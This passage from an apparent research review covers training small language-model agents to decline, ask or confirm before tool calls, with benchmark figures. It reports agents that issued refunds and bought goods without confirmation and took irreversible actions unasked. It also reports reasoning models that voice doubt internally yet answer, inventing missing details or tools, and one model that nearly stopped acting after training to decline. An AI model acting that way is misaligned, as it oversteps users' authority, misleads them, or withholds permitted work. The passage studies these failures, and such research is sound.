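| Filtered, with near misses | 86.7% | 89.6% | 73.9% | 64 |

Training examples with missing tools did not improve irrelevance detection. BFCL always includes a plausible tool, so the cue the model had learned never appeared. The examples did help when a user asked for a reply to someone who had never written, raising the share of these tasks the model handled correctly from 19% to 58%.

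The near misses raised irrelevance detection to 89.6%, about level with the original model. But the agent now issued refunds and bought goods without asking, and its success on refunds of delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the contrast between "this tool fits" and "this tool does not fit" made the agent more decisive about calling tools, so it skipped the confirmation that should follow that decision. The result shows that a better score for declining can hide more dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

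### Negative examples

Kovalenko and Redchych also trained the model on pairs of good and bad next steps. The 7,580 pairs covered mistakes such as inventing a tool, guessing missing information and deleting something without confirmation. They compared DPO with two methods that push down the probability of the bad step. The simpler of these, unlikelihood training, adds the loss

−log(1 − p)

for each token of the bad step, where p is the token's probability. All versions started from the model trained on filtered data and ran for 300 more steps. A control model spent those steps on ordinary fine-tuning.

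None of the three methods beat the control on new kinds of office tasks or in the shop. The control completed 83.7% of shop tasks, compared with 67.1% for DPO, 62.9% for unlikelihood training and 71.3% for the third method. DPO's negative examples did reduce the number of irreversible actions taken without confirmation from 24 to 5. No version of the model learned to ask which of two contacts with the same name the user meant, even though the training pairs included guessing as a mistake.

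One further run used training pairs in which the only bad steps were refusals where the model should have made a call. Irrelevance detection fell to 36.2%, compared with 77.5% for the control. The pairs mainly changed how readily the model called tools.

Ross and colleagues found that preference training worked better than fine-tuning alone. In many of their preference pairs, asking or declining was right and calling a tool was wrong. Kovalenko and Redchych used different models and pairs. They note that none of their pairs contrasted an appropriate refusal with a tool call, and they suggest testing that next.

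### Effects in smaller models

The researchers repeated two of the training runs on three more small models. Each cell gives the results for the original model, the model trained on filtered data, and the model trained with the missing-tool tasks added.

| Model | BFCL irrelevance detection | Shop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.8% → 75.0% → 75.0% | 74.4% → 82.6% → 77.9% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 100% → 73.8% → 78.8% | 13.9% → 39.7% → 34.5% |
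| Falcon3-3B | 34.6% → 34.2% → 37.9% | 8.2% → 35.4% → 17.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.2% → 35.4% → 43.8% | 12.6% → 53.6% → 45.9% |

Training on the filtered data lowered Qwen3-1.7B's irrelevance detection score by 46 points, compared with 14 for a larger model in the same family. Kovalenko and Redchych attribute the drop to the filter, but they did not train the smaller model on unfiltered data, so other parts of the training may have contributed. The result also comes from a single training run.

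Phi-4-mini originally scored 100% on irrelevance detection because BFCL's software could not find a readable call in any of its answers and so counted them all as correct refusals. Most of the answers were prose, often with the call written as Python code. The model scored 0% on requests that needed a call. When the researchers also accepted calls written in other formats, its irrelevance detection was 87.5% and its call accuracy 24.7%. Training taught it the right format, so the software could then detect both its suitable and unsuitable calls.

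After training on tasks with missing tools, Falcon3-3B almost stopped using new tools. In the shop, its calls fell from 6.20 per task to 0.01. It made no unsafe calls because it made hardly any calls, and most of the tasks it still completed probably required no action. Phi-4-mini's calls fell by about half.

The paper concludes that training models to decline makes them do less, and that this effect is stronger in smaller models. Its figures support the first claim better than the second. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the four models, lost 8 points in the shop, while the larger Falcon3-3B lost 18. A model's family, its original behavior and the format of its calls may matter as much as its size.

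### Reasoning models that express doubt and answer anyway

*AbstentionBench* tests whether reasoning at length helps a model notice that it cannot answer. It uses more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, outdated answers or missing details. In one, the user asks how much of a drug to give a dog but doesn't state the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. The researchers created unanswerable mathematics problems by deleting the text before the final question.

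AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and the 32-billion-parameter s1.1, with the instruction-tuned models they came from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training covers. They often invented details that were missing from the question. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

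The models' reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models show internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so. If so, part of the remedy is to teach models to act on doubt they already have, and a reward for abstaining could do this.

Neither reasoning model is small, but other results suggest that small models share the problem. Abstention also dropped after reinforcement learning in the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. Yin and colleagues found that small reasoning models invented tools and results more often. Size made little difference, since Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. A prompt that described when not to answer helped both kinds of model.

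### From questions to actions

A model that has learned to say "I don't know" to a history question may still invent a warehouse code when it calls a tool. To avoid inventing the code, it has to leave the argument unfilled and write something other than a tool call, or stop an action already under way, whereas the history question only requires it to withhold an answer.

The evidence that training transfers between sets of questions is fairly good. Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, and wrong answers also fell on three other sets of factual questions and on school mathematics. None of those tests involved an action. Some evidence also suggests transfer between tools. After Relign training, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated less on two parts of a separate collection of programming tools, at rates of 6.4% to 7.9% compared with 9.7% to 11.7%.

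Other results suggest that abstention is several skills rather than one. In *AbstentionBench*, no model was consistently best across the 20 datasets. Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning improved most kinds of abstention but weakened the kind an agent needs when a user leaves out a necessary detail, such as a warehouse code. In the study by Kovalenko and Redchych, learning to decline when a tool was missing did not carry over to declining when the wrong tool was present.

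The search agents in *To Answer or to Abstain* come closer to agent work, but they still abstain only from giving a final answer to a question. To test directly whether abstention transfers to agent tasks, researchers could train a small model to abstain on questions alone, then give it paired tasks like those in AgentAbstain, where a missing detail or failed tool is the only reason to stop. Until someone runs such a test, developers cannot assume that it does. Kovalenko and Redchych recommend writing examples of every decision the agent must make, including when to decline, ask and confirm.
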